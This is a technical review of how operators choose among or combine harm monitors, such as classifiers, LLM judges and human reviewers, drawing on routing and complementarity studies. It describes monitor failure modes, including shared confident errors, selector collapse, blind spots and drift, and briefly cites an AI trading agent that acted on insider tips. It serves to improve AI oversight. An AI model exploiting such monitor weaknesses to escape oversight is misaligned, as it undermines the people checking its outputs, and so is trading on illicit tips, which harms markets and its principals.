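A selector can beat the likelihood-ratio rule only by using information beyond the verdicts. In an earlier example, A was much better than B at catching harm in the 500 Korean cases. Among the cases that only A flags, 25 of the 35 Korean ones are harmful (71%), compared with 5 of the 145 others (about 3%).

An operator could therefore follow B in general but also accept A's flags on Korean cases. If a miss counts as ten false alarms, this policy's errors total 310, which is 90 less than the total for the best rule based on verdicts alone and achieves 60% of the headroom.

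*Dynamic classifier selection* applies this idea when nobody has named the useful slices in advance. Instead of checking the language, it looks up similar cases whose correct labels are known. Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997), in *Combination of multiple classifiers using local accuracy estimates*, introduced a widely used version. As Britto, Sabourin and Oliveira (2014), in *Dynamic selection of classifiers*, describe it, the procedure for a new case is:

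1. Run every classifier. If they all agree, accept their answer.
2. If they disagree, find the *K* labelled cases most similar to the new one.
3. Calculate how often each classifier is right on those neighbours.
4. Follow the classifier with the highest accuracy.

The first step makes the method a classifier for disputed cases, in the sense above. Woods's team also proposed a variant that counts only the neighbours to which a classifier gave the same answer as it gave to the new case. For monitors, this means judging a flag by how reliable that monitor's flags were on similar cases.

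Other methods choose a group of classifiers. *From dynamic classifier selection to dynamic ensemble selection* (Ko, Sabourin and Britto, 2008) proposed several such methods, which Britto's review calls KNORA. One version keeps only the classifiers that are right on every neighbour and lets them vote. If none qualifies, it repeats the test on a smaller neighbourhood. Another gives each classifier one vote for every neighbour it got right. These methods both choose and combine, since a vote still settles the case.

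#### Rare harm and noisy labels

Local accuracy is a poor guide when harmful cases are rare. If 2% of the labelled cases are harmful and the seven neighbours were a random sample of them, there would be an 87% chance that none of the seven was harmful. Local accuracy would then measure only false alarms, and a monitor that passed everything would get a perfect score. A suspicious case will have more harmful neighbours than a random sample would, but local accuracy will still be biased towards lax monitors.

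Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti, in *Dynamic Classifier Selection*, recommend rebalancing the labelled set, for example by adding artificial examples of the rare class. They also describe a filter for cases whose neighbours come from more than one class. It drops any classifier that doesn't correctly label both members of at least one pair of neighbours from different classes, so it would drop a monitor that approves everything. On 40 datasets with a rare class, the filter significantly improved several selection methods.

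Wrong labels harm case-by-case selection more than a fixed rule, because each decision depends on only a few labels. *A Method For Dynamic Ensemble Selection Based on a Filter* (2018) shows that noise among the neighbouring cases can make these methods fail, sometimes leaving them slightly worse than the alternatives. Selection can be hard even when a good monitor is available. *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* describes an earlier experiment that guaranteed at least one correct classifier for every training case, and the selection methods still struggled to pick it.

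#### Comparisons with fixed alternatives

Woods's team tested local accuracy on five datasets and found it did well against some other ways of combining classifiers. Ko and colleagues later wrote that traditional dynamic selection had proved no better than *static selection*, which chooses one group of classifiers and uses it on every case. Their own methods, in which the chosen classifiers vote, did better than static selection, though Ko limits this claim to "some cases" in the thesis.

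Britto's team counted the results of published experiments up to 2014:

| Dynamic selection compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single best classifier | 467 | 45 | 273 |
| A combination of all classifiers | 403 | 23 | 308 |
| Static selection | 84 | 0 | 39 |

The advantage over combining everything is modest, and many of these results come from researchers who had just invented a selection method. Who runs the tests can make a large difference. KNORA beat the combination of all classifiers in 48 of 56 comparisons by Ko's team, which invented it, but lost 37 of 44 in a later study by a team that had developed a competing method.

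Britto and colleagues also examined 12 datasets that several studies had in common. Dynamic selection had the best average rank on all 12, but it did not significantly beat both the single best classifier and the combination of all classifiers on any of them. It significantly beat the single best on four datasets and the combination on five others, and neither difference was significant on the remaining three. With only about ten experiments per dataset, the tests could easily have missed a small advantage.

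Dynamic selection therefore looks like a way to avoid picking the worse simple alternative when you don't know which one that is. An operator with labelled cases can often find out by testing both.

The survey by Cruz and colleagues is more favorable to case-by-case selection. They ran 18 selection methods on 30 datasets under the same conditions, and most of the methods beat the single best classifier, static selection and a majority vote. Eight of the ten best methods chose a group of classifiers instead of just one. But the pool consisted of 100 perceptrons, very simple classifiers that each draw one straight boundary between classes, and the top six methods were only about as good as strong standard classifiers such as random forests. An operator may therefore gain as much from obtaining a better monitor as from selecting among weak ones.

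#### Why not copy the neighbours' label?

An operator who has found seven similar labelled cases could also skip the monitors and use the majority label of those cases. *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (Cruz, Zakane and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches on the same 30 datasets. The majority label was right 77.4% of the time, the locally most accurate classifier 79.9%, and the best method, which learns from many measures of local competence, 83.9%.

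The team attributes this advantage to hard cases, those whose neighbours mostly have a different label. When about 70% of the neighbours had a different label, copying the majority label was right about 5% of the time, while the best selection methods were right more than half the time. Copying did better on easy cases. It fails on hard ones almost by definition, because most of the neighbours have the wrong label. The overall averages are better evidence, and they suggest that past cases are more useful for deciding which monitor to trust than for deciding the verdict directly.

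### Averaging and clearer instructions against routing

The most direct comparison for language-model judges is in Lail and Markham's *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), which used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2. In this test, a judge scores each of four responses from 1 to 10, and is right only if the correct response scores higher than the other three.

Lail and Markham tried averaging the scores from eight runs of the same judge. They also added one sentence to the prompt with a criterion for the type of question. For safety questions, the criterion was whether the response appropriately refuses harmful requests. For routing, they ran a smaller model and used the larger one more heavily on responses where the smaller model's scores varied between runs. A "soft blend" instead weighted both models' scores according to this variation.

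| Method | Accuracy | Cost relative to one run of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one run | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one run, with criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, eight runs | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight runs, with criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs, with criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Routing by variation | 74.9% | 1.6 |
| Soft blend | 80.2% | 6.1 |

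Running the small model eight times on everything was cheaper and more accurate than routing. The best result, 85.8%, came from another small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with eight runs and the criterion, at 1.3 times the baseline cost.

Routing did badly because the variation between runs only weakly predicted error, with an AUROC of about 0.60. The format made it worse, since a better score for one response seldom changes which of the four ranks first. The two routing results come from about 340 held-out examples and have margins of error above four points, so the soft blend could be as good as eight runs of GPT-5.4, though it costs more.

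Part of the benefit of averaging may be specific to this test. In single runs, 20.4% of examples ended in a tie for the highest score, and Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error. Averaging eight runs reduced ties to 4.5%. If the correct response was usually among those tied, breaking ties at random would have given single runs much of the same improvement. A monitor that gives yes-or-no verdicts doesn't produce ties of this kind.

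The eight runs also came from one model, whereas Apollo's researchers got better results by averaging different models. Lail and Markham's experiment is therefore good evidence against routing cases by how much a judge varies between runs, but it doesn't test a selector trained to identify which of several different monitors is right.

Adding the criterion is itself a kind of selection, because the prompt depends on the type of question. Lail and Markham took the type from the benchmark's labels. An operator would have to predict the type, but could then improve the judge at almost no cost. On safety questions, the criterion raised GPT-5.4's single-run accuracy from 87.3% to 90.6%.

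### Where choosing has the advantage

The experiments differ in what they chose among, which goes a long way towards explaining why they disagree:

| Experiments | Pool | Choosing compared with combining |
|---|---|---|
| Britto and colleagues, 12 shared datasets | Varied classifiers | Clearly better on 5, no clear difference on 7 |
| Cruz and colleagues, 30 datasets | 100 weak classifiers | Most methods beat a majority vote |
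| Zhu and colleagues, 8 tasks | Up to 7 judges | Higher risk, but fewer calls |
| Lail and Markham, RewardBench 2 | A small and a large judge | Routing less accurate and more expensive |

Choosing has an advantage when calls are expensive, because a combination rule may need every verdict, though some rules need fewer. If B runs first in the running example, an operator who flags only when both monitors flag has to run A on just the 310 cases that B flagged. If both kinds of error cost the same, this avoids 60 errors, so it is worthwhile when a call to A costs less than about a fifth as much as a false alarm.

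To flag every case that either monitor flags, the operator has to run A on the 9,690 cases that B passed. If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the benefit is equivalent to avoiding 150 false alarms, so each call to A must cost less than 1.5% as much as a false alarm. Running A on only the 490 Korean cases that B passed is equivalent to avoiding 240 false alarms, and is worthwhile if each call costs up to about half as much as a false alarm.

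The Korean example also shows the value of a strong specialist when the operator can recognise which cases it handles well. Cruz's survey includes an extreme case, an artificial problem in which each class occupies several separate regions. With five linear classifiers, each useful only in part of the space, dynamic selection was right on 94% to 96% of cases. AdaBoost, which combines classifiers with fixed weights, was right on 70.1%. This problem is ideal for selection because it has no mislabelled cases and an obvious geometry, but text about harmful requests is unlikely to divide so neatly.

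Weak monitors can also give selection an advantage over combination, because a plain vote gives every monitor equal weight on every case. Britto's team suspects that this explains the five datasets where dynamic selection beat the combination but not the single best classifier. In those cases, the operator may not need case-by-case selection, because dropping the weak monitors or giving them less weight could achieve the same thing.

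Dynamic selection seems to work best when labelled cases are plentiful. On the four datasets where it clearly beat the single best classifier, there were more than 200 cases for every feature, and a case's nearest neighbour had the same label at least 90% of the time. Cruz's team likewise found that the size of the labelled set affected accuracy more than the number of classifiers did. But Britto and colleagues cite an experiment on handwritten digits, with training sets of 5,000 to 180,000 examples, in which a single well-trained classifier overtook dynamic selection once there was enough data. An operator with that many labels should first try using them to train a better monitor.

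## Dividing cases between human reviewers and AI monitors

Human reviewers are often the last and most expensive monitor in a pipeline. They also differ from the other monitors in ways that affect which cases an operator should give them.

Human reviewers have limited time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which reviewers checked about 25 sentences an hour for factual errors. At that speed, one person would need about 13 hours for the 320 cases on which A and B disagree in the running example, and about 400 hours for all 10,000. People also tire, but the experiments below can't show how much this matters, because most of their sessions lasted an hour or two, while someone reviewing live traffic may do it all day.

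Reviewers vary, too. In the DeepMind experiment, individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of five or six people was right 80.6% of the time. Differences in committee size can therefore distort a comparison. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that some early data had about seven reviewers per question, while the groups with AI help had about three. The larger committees voted more accurately, which reversed the apparent effect of the help until the team removed the early data.

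A classifier gives the same verdict whether or not another monitor has already run, but a person may decide differently after reading an AI's opinion. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini write that doctors often rely too much or too little on AI second opinions. If reviewers copy an AI's mistakes, a selector can't correct those mistakes by sending them the cases.

### Early results with doctors

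*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a selector that either accepts an AI's reading of a medical image or passes the image to a clinician. CoDoC learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in each past case. It estimates at which confidence scores the clinician would do better than the AI, and defers to the clinician at those scores.

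CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid a problem with the simpler method of trying many thresholds on past cases and keeping the best. When few of those cases involve disease, many thresholds do equally well on them but may perform very differently on new patients.

The team tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer. The standard procedure, in which two people read each image and a third may settle disputes, caught 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the other women. CoDoC caught 71.0% and cleared 95.1% with one setting, and caught 68.3% and cleared 96.9% with another. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the preprint's rounded rates for the second setting imply about 20%. They also report that clinicians would have had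 two thirds fewer cases to read.

CoDoC did less well in tuberculosis screening, where it helped with only three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, the team showed that no rule based on the AI's confidence could have improved results significantly.

All these results come from records of decisions clinicians had already made. Readers who received only the deferred images might perform differently, because those images would be unusually hard and disease might be more common among them. The approach has also spread to other diagnoses. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for staging liver fibrosis that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

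### Fact-checking with people and Gemini

Jain's team studied a task closer to AI monitoring, in which reviewers decided whether a sentence written by Gemini was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users, and three trained fact-checkers had labelled each one. The reviewers in the experiment came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and had no special training in fact-checking.

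The AI monitor was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. It checked every sentence 50 times. The team discarded badly formatted attempts, which left about 33 per sentence, and took the most common verdict. The monitor's confidence, which could range from 0.5 to 1, was the share of attempts that agreed with this verdict.

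The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the human majority on 80.6% (84.7% according to an appendix). Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower and the AI decided the rest.

On the 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time (about 169 sentences) and the human majority 71.3% of the time (about 200). The net gain of 30 correct sentences is 1.6% of 1,918, which matches the difference between 87.7% and 89.3%. That gain took about 60 hours of reviewing, or two hours per additional correct sentence.

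The same figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences and people on about 82%. The AI's accuracy was thus 32 points lower on the sentences it was unsure about, but people's was only 11 points lower. Dividing the cases worked because those sentences were hard for the AI in particular. If people's accuracy had dropped as much as the AI's, the AI would still have been more accurate on them.

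The team chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on these same 1,918 sentences, so the gain may be slightly too high. But the exact value was not critical, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. When the team later collected new human verdicts and kept the threshold at 0.62, accuracy was 90.3%, so the first result is unlikely to have been due to lucky human verdicts. This second test reused the same sentences and AI verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the threshold would work on new sentences.

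#### Showing the evidence without the verdict

The team also tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. There were ten separate groups, averaging 72 people. One had no help, and the others each saw different parts of the AI's output. On the 280 sentences, people without help were right 67.3% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement.

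These quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, so they did no measurable harm. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were 86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right on only about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong.

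The improvement from quotations is less certain than it looks, because the team compared nine kinds of help with the same baseline. Even if none of them worked, the chance that at least one would look this good could be as high as one in five.

The team then collected more verdicts from people who saw the quotations and took the majority verdict, which raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 89.3% to 91.3%. But people who had taken part before could join this round, so practice may explain much of the rise. In a later round with practised reviewers, accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations. By then, individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round.

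Practice also changed the effect of showing reviewers the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence. On the 280 sentences, practised reviewers were right 74.1% of the time on their own and 70.0% of the time when they saw that output. An operator therefore has to repeat such tests as reviewers improve.

### Eight datasets for AI oversight

Shi's team tried dividing cases on a much wider range of tasks. Their 416 reviewers gave 35,613 verdicts on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, including whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which statements about a culture were true. Three people answered each question without help, three others answered it with one kind of AI help, and another three answered it with a second kind.

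Without help, the committees of three were right on 62.5% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. An oracle selector, which picks the right answer whenever either has it, would therefore score 78.0%, 12.7 points more than Sonnet alone.

People also complemented Sonnet better than a second AI would have. On the test questions, the phi coefficient was 0.41 between people and an AI, but 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. An oracle choosing between the two AIs would have scored 74.9%, compared with at least 78.1% for one choosing between people and either AI.

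#### Selectors based on confidence

To use these differences, the team needed to know which verdicts to trust. They tried each model's stated confidence, how far five of its answers agreed, and two measures based on how its answers were spread, using these scores either directly or after recalibration. One rule followed either the committee or the AI, whichever had the higher confidence. Another switched to the committee when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. A third used logistic regression to predict whether the committee and the AI would each be right.

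There were 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence signal, a calibration method and a pairing of people with an AI. Even with the rule that did best on each configuration's test questions, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This baseline is demanding because it uses hindsight to choose between people and the AI for each dataset. Across all test questions, the best combination of Sonnet and unassisted people scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone, which closed about 8% of the headroom.

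The confidence signals discriminated only moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for agreement within the human committee. Recalibration didn't necessarily improve these scores.

Some selectors almost always followed the AI. With Gemini, the logistic regression did so on every question and the threshold rule on 98% of them. The AI could also be consistently wrong. In 39 cases involving unsafe tasks for the household robot, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times, so a selector that relied on agreement between Sonnet's answers kept the wrong verdict.

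#### Selectors that read the model's internals

A model's activations might reveal more than its answers do. The team tested this on Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model whose activations they could read:

- **Probes** read the activations at the end of an answer and estimated whether it was right.
- **Confidence LoRA**, a small trained addition to the model, made the same estimate from the question, the reasoning and the answer.
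- **SWAG-LoRA** averaged over many plausible versions of such an addition, to allow for uncertainty about its weights.
- **An oracle-trained probe** read only the question and predicted whether a person would do better than Qwen.

None of the methods consistently beat the better of the two sources, people or Qwen. Confidence LoRA came closest, beating both on four of the eight datasets by up to 2.9 points. But it trailed the better source by 4.6 points on factual questions and 8.6 on questions about bias. The oracle-trained probe addressed the problem of choosing between the sources most directly, but it chose people for 95.8% of questions.

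In a separate test on an earlier set of questions, Confidence LoRA had an average AUROC of 0.73 within each dataset, compared with 0.70 for agreement among five answers. A hypothetical estimator given the correctness of Qwen's other four answers would have reached 0.86, so better confidence estimates are possible. But a selector also has to predict when people will be right, and the team's best attempt at this had an AUROC of only 0.61.

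#### Selectors based on the type of question

People and AI models had different strengths. On robot tasks with specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, and people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. An operator who refused a task whenever either people or Sonnet refused it would catch 48 more unsafe tasks than Sonnet alone, but would also wrongly refuse 15 more safe ones. This fixed rule needs no selector, but people would have to review every task.

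On the questions about culture, the number of statements Sonnet marked as true was an even more useful clue. When Sonnet marked more than one, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, people were right in 20 and Sonnet in 133. Following people only when Sonnet marked more than one would have corrected a net 73 of 1,227 answers, or about 6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the best rule the team tested. But most questions in this dataset have exactly one true statement, so the clue may reflect how the dataset's creators wrote the questions.

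Such patterns may not carry over to other data. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found, for example, that people were good at spotting social manipulation and AI was good at spotting technical threats. Shi's team turned these findings into instructions for a language model, which chose between people and GPT-5.4 mini. On average, its choices scored 1.1 points lower than using the AI alone. They scored 4.6 points higher on questions about deception but 6.9 points lower on questions about culture.

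Developers face the same choice when they collect *preference labels*, which are records of which of two AI responses a person prefers, used to train models. In one of Shi's datasets, the task was to predict an earlier participant's choice. People disagreed with Sonnet on 67 of the nearly identical test pairs and were right on 42 of them. On the other pairs, Sonnet was right in 75 disagreements and people were right in 28. Sending only the nearly identical pairs to people would have gotten 17 more of the 412 pairs right than using Sonnet alone, a gain of about 4 percentage points.

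But this evidence for routing preference labels is weak. The rule comes from the same pairs it would be judged on, and reviewers didn't see the earlier part of each conversation. People were right on 46.1% of these pairs and Sonnet on 53.4%, while guessing would average 50%. The oracle's score of 70.4% is unimpressive, since an oracle choosing the better of two independent coin flips would score 75%.

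### How AI advice can remove the useful corrections

Shi's team tested two ways to help reviewers. In the first, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with short reasons, in random order. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the reviewer.

Neither Sonnet's suggestions nor Gemini's help changed the committees' overall accuracy much. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. On questions that the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini.

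The table shows what this means for a selector. The oracle scores in the assisted rows and all the phi values follow from the percentages the team reports.

| AI monitor and help given | Committee | AI | Oracle selector | Headroom | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 62.5% | 65.3% | 78.0% | 12.7 points | 0.39 |
| Sonnet, suggested answers | 61.7% | 65.3% | 72.4% | 7.1 points | 0.62 |
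| Gemini, no help | 62.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% | 13.2 points | 0.41 |
| Gemini, smaller questions | 64.5% | 63.4% | 71.4% | 6.9 points | 0.68 |

Gemini's help made the committees more accurate but nearly halved the headroom. With either kind of help, people's errors overlapped with the AI's about as much as Sonnet's errors overlap with Gemini's. An operator paying for a human reviewer with such help would get little more independence than from a second model.

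A selector gains little from improvements on cases the AI gets right, because it can follow the AI there anyway. When the team combined individual reviewers with the AI, selection removed most of these improvements. The losses on cases the AI got wrong remained. They were 7.2 points with Sonnet's suggestions and 1.7 points with Gemini's help, though the 1.7-point loss could be due to chance.

In one example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. All three people who judged the report without help correctly said it wasn't deceptive. Sonnet suggested both possible answers, with a reason for each, and all three people who saw these suggestions chose the wrong answer. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a selector to send the case to people, but that would have fixed the error only if they hadn't seen Sonnet's suggestions.

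Offering alternatives did not prevent this. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on preference pairs. When Gemini divided questions into smaller ones, it often left people with nothing to answer independently. On the questions about culture, it had already filled in 96% of the answers.

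The team collected each condition in a separate study and has no record of random assignment, so these comparisons are not a randomised experiment. The models also had web search when they answered factual and cultural questions themselves, but not when they helped reviewers. Still, Jain's groups, which worked at the same time, showed a similar pattern when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

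Xu and colleagues did not find the same loss. They showed people an AI's two most likely answers, but only on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase was not significant. Suggestions may do less harm when the AI is visibly unsure, but a system that relies on people to catch the AI's confident errors can't count on this benefit. A cautious operator can record each reviewer's verdict before showing them any advice. Shi's team suggested this order but did not test it.

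### Why the results differ

Xu's team also divided cases by confidence, so their study is a useful third comparison. The figures for Shi's team cover Sonnet and unassisted people on the test questions.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 1,918 | 952 | 3,163 |
| Datasets | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| AI answers per case | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| AI accuracy | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
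| Human majority | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| Best division | 89.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% |
| Cases used to fit the rule | The test cases | Separate cases | Separate cases |

The headline results differ partly because they were measured differently. Jain's gain of 1.6 points is for one dataset, while Shi's loss of 0.3 is an average over many configurations. When Shi's team pooled their test questions, they found a gain of about 1 point. Xu's gain of 0.4 points amounts to only about four cases, too few to distinguish from chance.

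The task probably explains much of the remaining difference. All three studies included factual questions that people could research online, and dividing cases helped with these in each study. Xu's best rule raised accuracy on them from 86.7% to 88.3%. Shi's raised it from 81.2% to 86.2% with Sonnet, but only from 89.2% to 89.6% with Gemini. No study changed the task while keeping the people, models and methods the same, so the evidence for this explanation is only a pattern across datasets.

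**Web search** could explain why factual questions suit this approach, because people can check a claim themselves instead of relying on judgment. Searching is less helpful for deciding whether an AI's message is deceptive. None of the three studies compared the same reviewers with and without search, and Shi's team doesn't know which reviewers used the internet.

**The number of AI answers** has been tested only indirectly. Xu's team collected 20 answers per case and still gained very little, but they used the model's stated confidence instead of how much its answers agreed. Collecting more answers also can't expose an error that a model makes every time. In Shi's tests, Qwen gave five identical answers to 62% of the questions about sabotage by AI agents.

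**The quality of the confidence scores** is the explanation with the most direct evidence. In Xu's study, every measure of the AI's confidence was close to chance on questions about deception, which gave a selector little basis for choosing between the AI and a person. Shi's team tested many signals and found that better calibration was not enough. Even when the AI was genuinely uncertain, people were not always more accurate. When at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people were right in 33 disagreements about culture and Sonnet in 17, but on reasoning questions Sonnet was right in 17 and people in 11.

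Jain's team chose the threshold using the same cases on which they measured the gain, which favoured their result. But Shi's team also gave their selectors an advantage by reporting the best rule for each configuration, and the average was still negative. Shi's team fitted each rule to all their training datasets together, which might have hidden differences between tasks. Xu's team fitted separate thresholds for different groups of datasets and still gained little, so pooling the datasets is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

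Jain's team could test the effect of the number of answers without collecting new human verdicts. They already have up to 50 AI answers for each sentence, so they could recalculate the AI's verdict and confidence from five of them and see how much of the 1.6-point gain remains.

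## How selectors fail and how to find out

Researchers tested the selectors described in the previous sections on cases with known labels. In live use, an operator rarely learns whether a verdict was right, so a selector can fail for a long time before anyone notices.

### Confident errors that the monitors share

If the operator escalates only disagreements, reviewers never see the 60 errors that A and B share in the running example. Users may complain about the 50 that are false alarms. But the log shows two "harmless" verdicts for each of the 10 misses, just as it does for each of the 9,500 harmless cases that both monitors passed.

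A cascade has a similar weakness if its first model is often confident when it is wrong. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and escalated the least confident answers to a larger model. This worked better than escalating at random on reading comprehension and topic classification. On a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, the small models were often sure of wrong answers, and their confidence was practically no better than chance at predicting which errors the larger model would correct (average AUROC 0.51). Escalating half of those questions gave an accuracy of 20% to 25%, while an oracle escalating the same number would have reached 33% to 36%.

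When every monitor misses a problem, ordinary logs contain no sign of the error, so the operator has to look for such misses by reviewing a random sample of the cases that every monitor passed. When a reviewer finds one, the operator can search the logs for similar cases and try candidate monitors on them.

### Collapse to one choice

A selector has collapsed if it sends nearly every case to the same monitor, whatever the case contains. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, May 2026) trained three routers to predict the cheapest of four Gemma 4 models that would answer a question well. The smallest model was the correct choice for 79.3% of questions. On 3,000 test questions, the routers chose correctly 79.27%, 79.30% and 79.40% of the time, about as often as if they had always picked the smallest model.

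A model's *recall* is how often the router chose it when it was the correct choice. Recall was zero for the three larger models, except that one router sent one of them 3.6% of the questions it should have received. Garg and Sagtani then replaced the question features with random numbers and, in a separate test, shuffled the labels. Accuracy was 79.30% both times, so the routers had evidently learned nothing useful from the questions.

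Giving the rarer labels more weight can prevent a router from collapsing without making its choices much better. In one case, it made a router use all four models, with recalls of 47%, 13%, 9% and 55%. These average 31%, compared with 25% for choosing at random, so the features may contain little information, although Garg and Sagtani conclude that the task is learnable.

The running example shows how to compare accuracy with recall. Here, a monitor's recall covers the cases where only it is right, 130 for A and 190 for B. As before, B counts as the correct choice whenever the monitors agree.

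| Selector | Accuracy of the choice | Recall for A | Recall for B | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 98.7% | 0% | 100% | 190 |
| Learned selector | 98.8% | 23% | 89% | 180 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 220 |

The learned selector correctly follows A on 30 cases and wrongly follows it on 20. Its accuracy is close to the collapsed selector's, but its recall for A shows that it has learned something. The coin toss has higher recall for A and makes more errors than either, so high recall for one monitor isn't enough. An operator should also calculate recall on harmful cases alone, because the learned selector would not have prevented any misses if all 30 of its correct choices of A were on harmless cases.

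A selector can also collapse onto the most expensive option. Moslem and Kelleher describe work by Lai and Ye on routers that predict a score for each model and pick the model with the highest score. As the budget grew, these routers increasingly chose the most expensive model even where a cheaper one would have been good enough. The predicted scores were often nearly tied, so small errors changed the choice. Training the selector directly to predict which of two monitors will do better, as later versions of SATzilla did with solvers, addresses this cause.

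*Breaking the Tie* (2026) blames noisy labels instead, because one lucky or unlucky answer can determine which model counts as best for a question. It proposes grouping similar questions and training on how well each model does across the group. This should make the labels steadier, but it also averages away any differences within a group that a selector might have used.

### A selector with the same blind spot as its monitor

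Some selectors read the same features as the monitor whose errors they are supposed to predict. SafeRoute, for example, reads the small guard's last hidden state. If that state does not encode a request's harmful purpose, the guard will pass the request and the selector will have no signal that the large guard is needed.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) demonstrated the problem in image classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. It measured confidence by the *margin*, the gap between the scores of the two most likely answers. Pasting the same bird onto a different background changed the margin. An escalation rule based on the margin would therefore depend partly on the background, which can also mislead the classifier.

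Overall recall can hide such a blind spot. Suppose A is the small guard and B is the large one, and B would correct A on 190 cases, made up of 150 false alarms and 40 misses. A selector that sends B 120 of the false alarms and 4 of the misses has a recall of 65% overall but only 10% on the misses. An operator can check for this by calculating recall separately for each type of attack. SafeRoute did reasonably well on a check of this kind. Lee and colleagues found that, of eight jailbreak methods, both the router and the oracle called the large guard most often for attacks that rely on persuasion, where the small guard made more errors. Shared features therefore don't always produce a shared blind spot.

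Another check is to change something irrelevant to harm, such as the formatting of a request, and see whether the selector's choice changes. If it does, or if recall is low for some attacks, the operator can add features from another source, such as the conversation's length or the tools an agent has used. The operator can also send the large guard a random share of the cases the selector would leave to the small one. This works whatever the features are, but it will catch only that share of the errors.

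### Drift

A selector depends on a record of which monitor is good at what, and that record goes out of date when a supplier updates a monitor or the mix of cases changes. In an earlier example, an operator followed B but also accepted A's flags on Korean cases. Counting each miss as ten false alarms, the error total was 310. If an update stopped A from flagging the 25 harmful Korean cases that only A had caught, the total would rise to 560, slightly worse than the 550 for B alone.

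This change would be visible without labels, because the number of Korean cases that only A flags would fall from 35 to 10. But the number would also fall if people sent fewer harmful requests in Korean. The operator can check whether A itself has changed by rerunning it on a saved set of labelled cases and comparing its new verdicts with its earlier ones.

A change in the mix of cases can harm a selector as much as an update can. Garg and Sagtani's routers were trained on general instructions, and their accuracy was about 79% on those but 39% on medical questions. The collapsed routers still chose the smallest model, which was the correct choice much less often for medical questions.

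Switching a selector on can cause drift. *Lodestar* (2026), which describes a router that spreads requests across servers, calls this a circular dependency because the routing policy determines which data the system sees, and those data determine the next policy. Similarly, if a selector sends hard cases to monitor B, B's past accuracy on ordinary cases becomes a poor guide to its future accuracy. Human reviewers' accuracy may change too. In a user study in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), participants were less accurate on whichever class made up most of the cases they received. The evidence is inconclusive, but it suggests that an operator should measure reviewers on the mix of cases the selector sends them.

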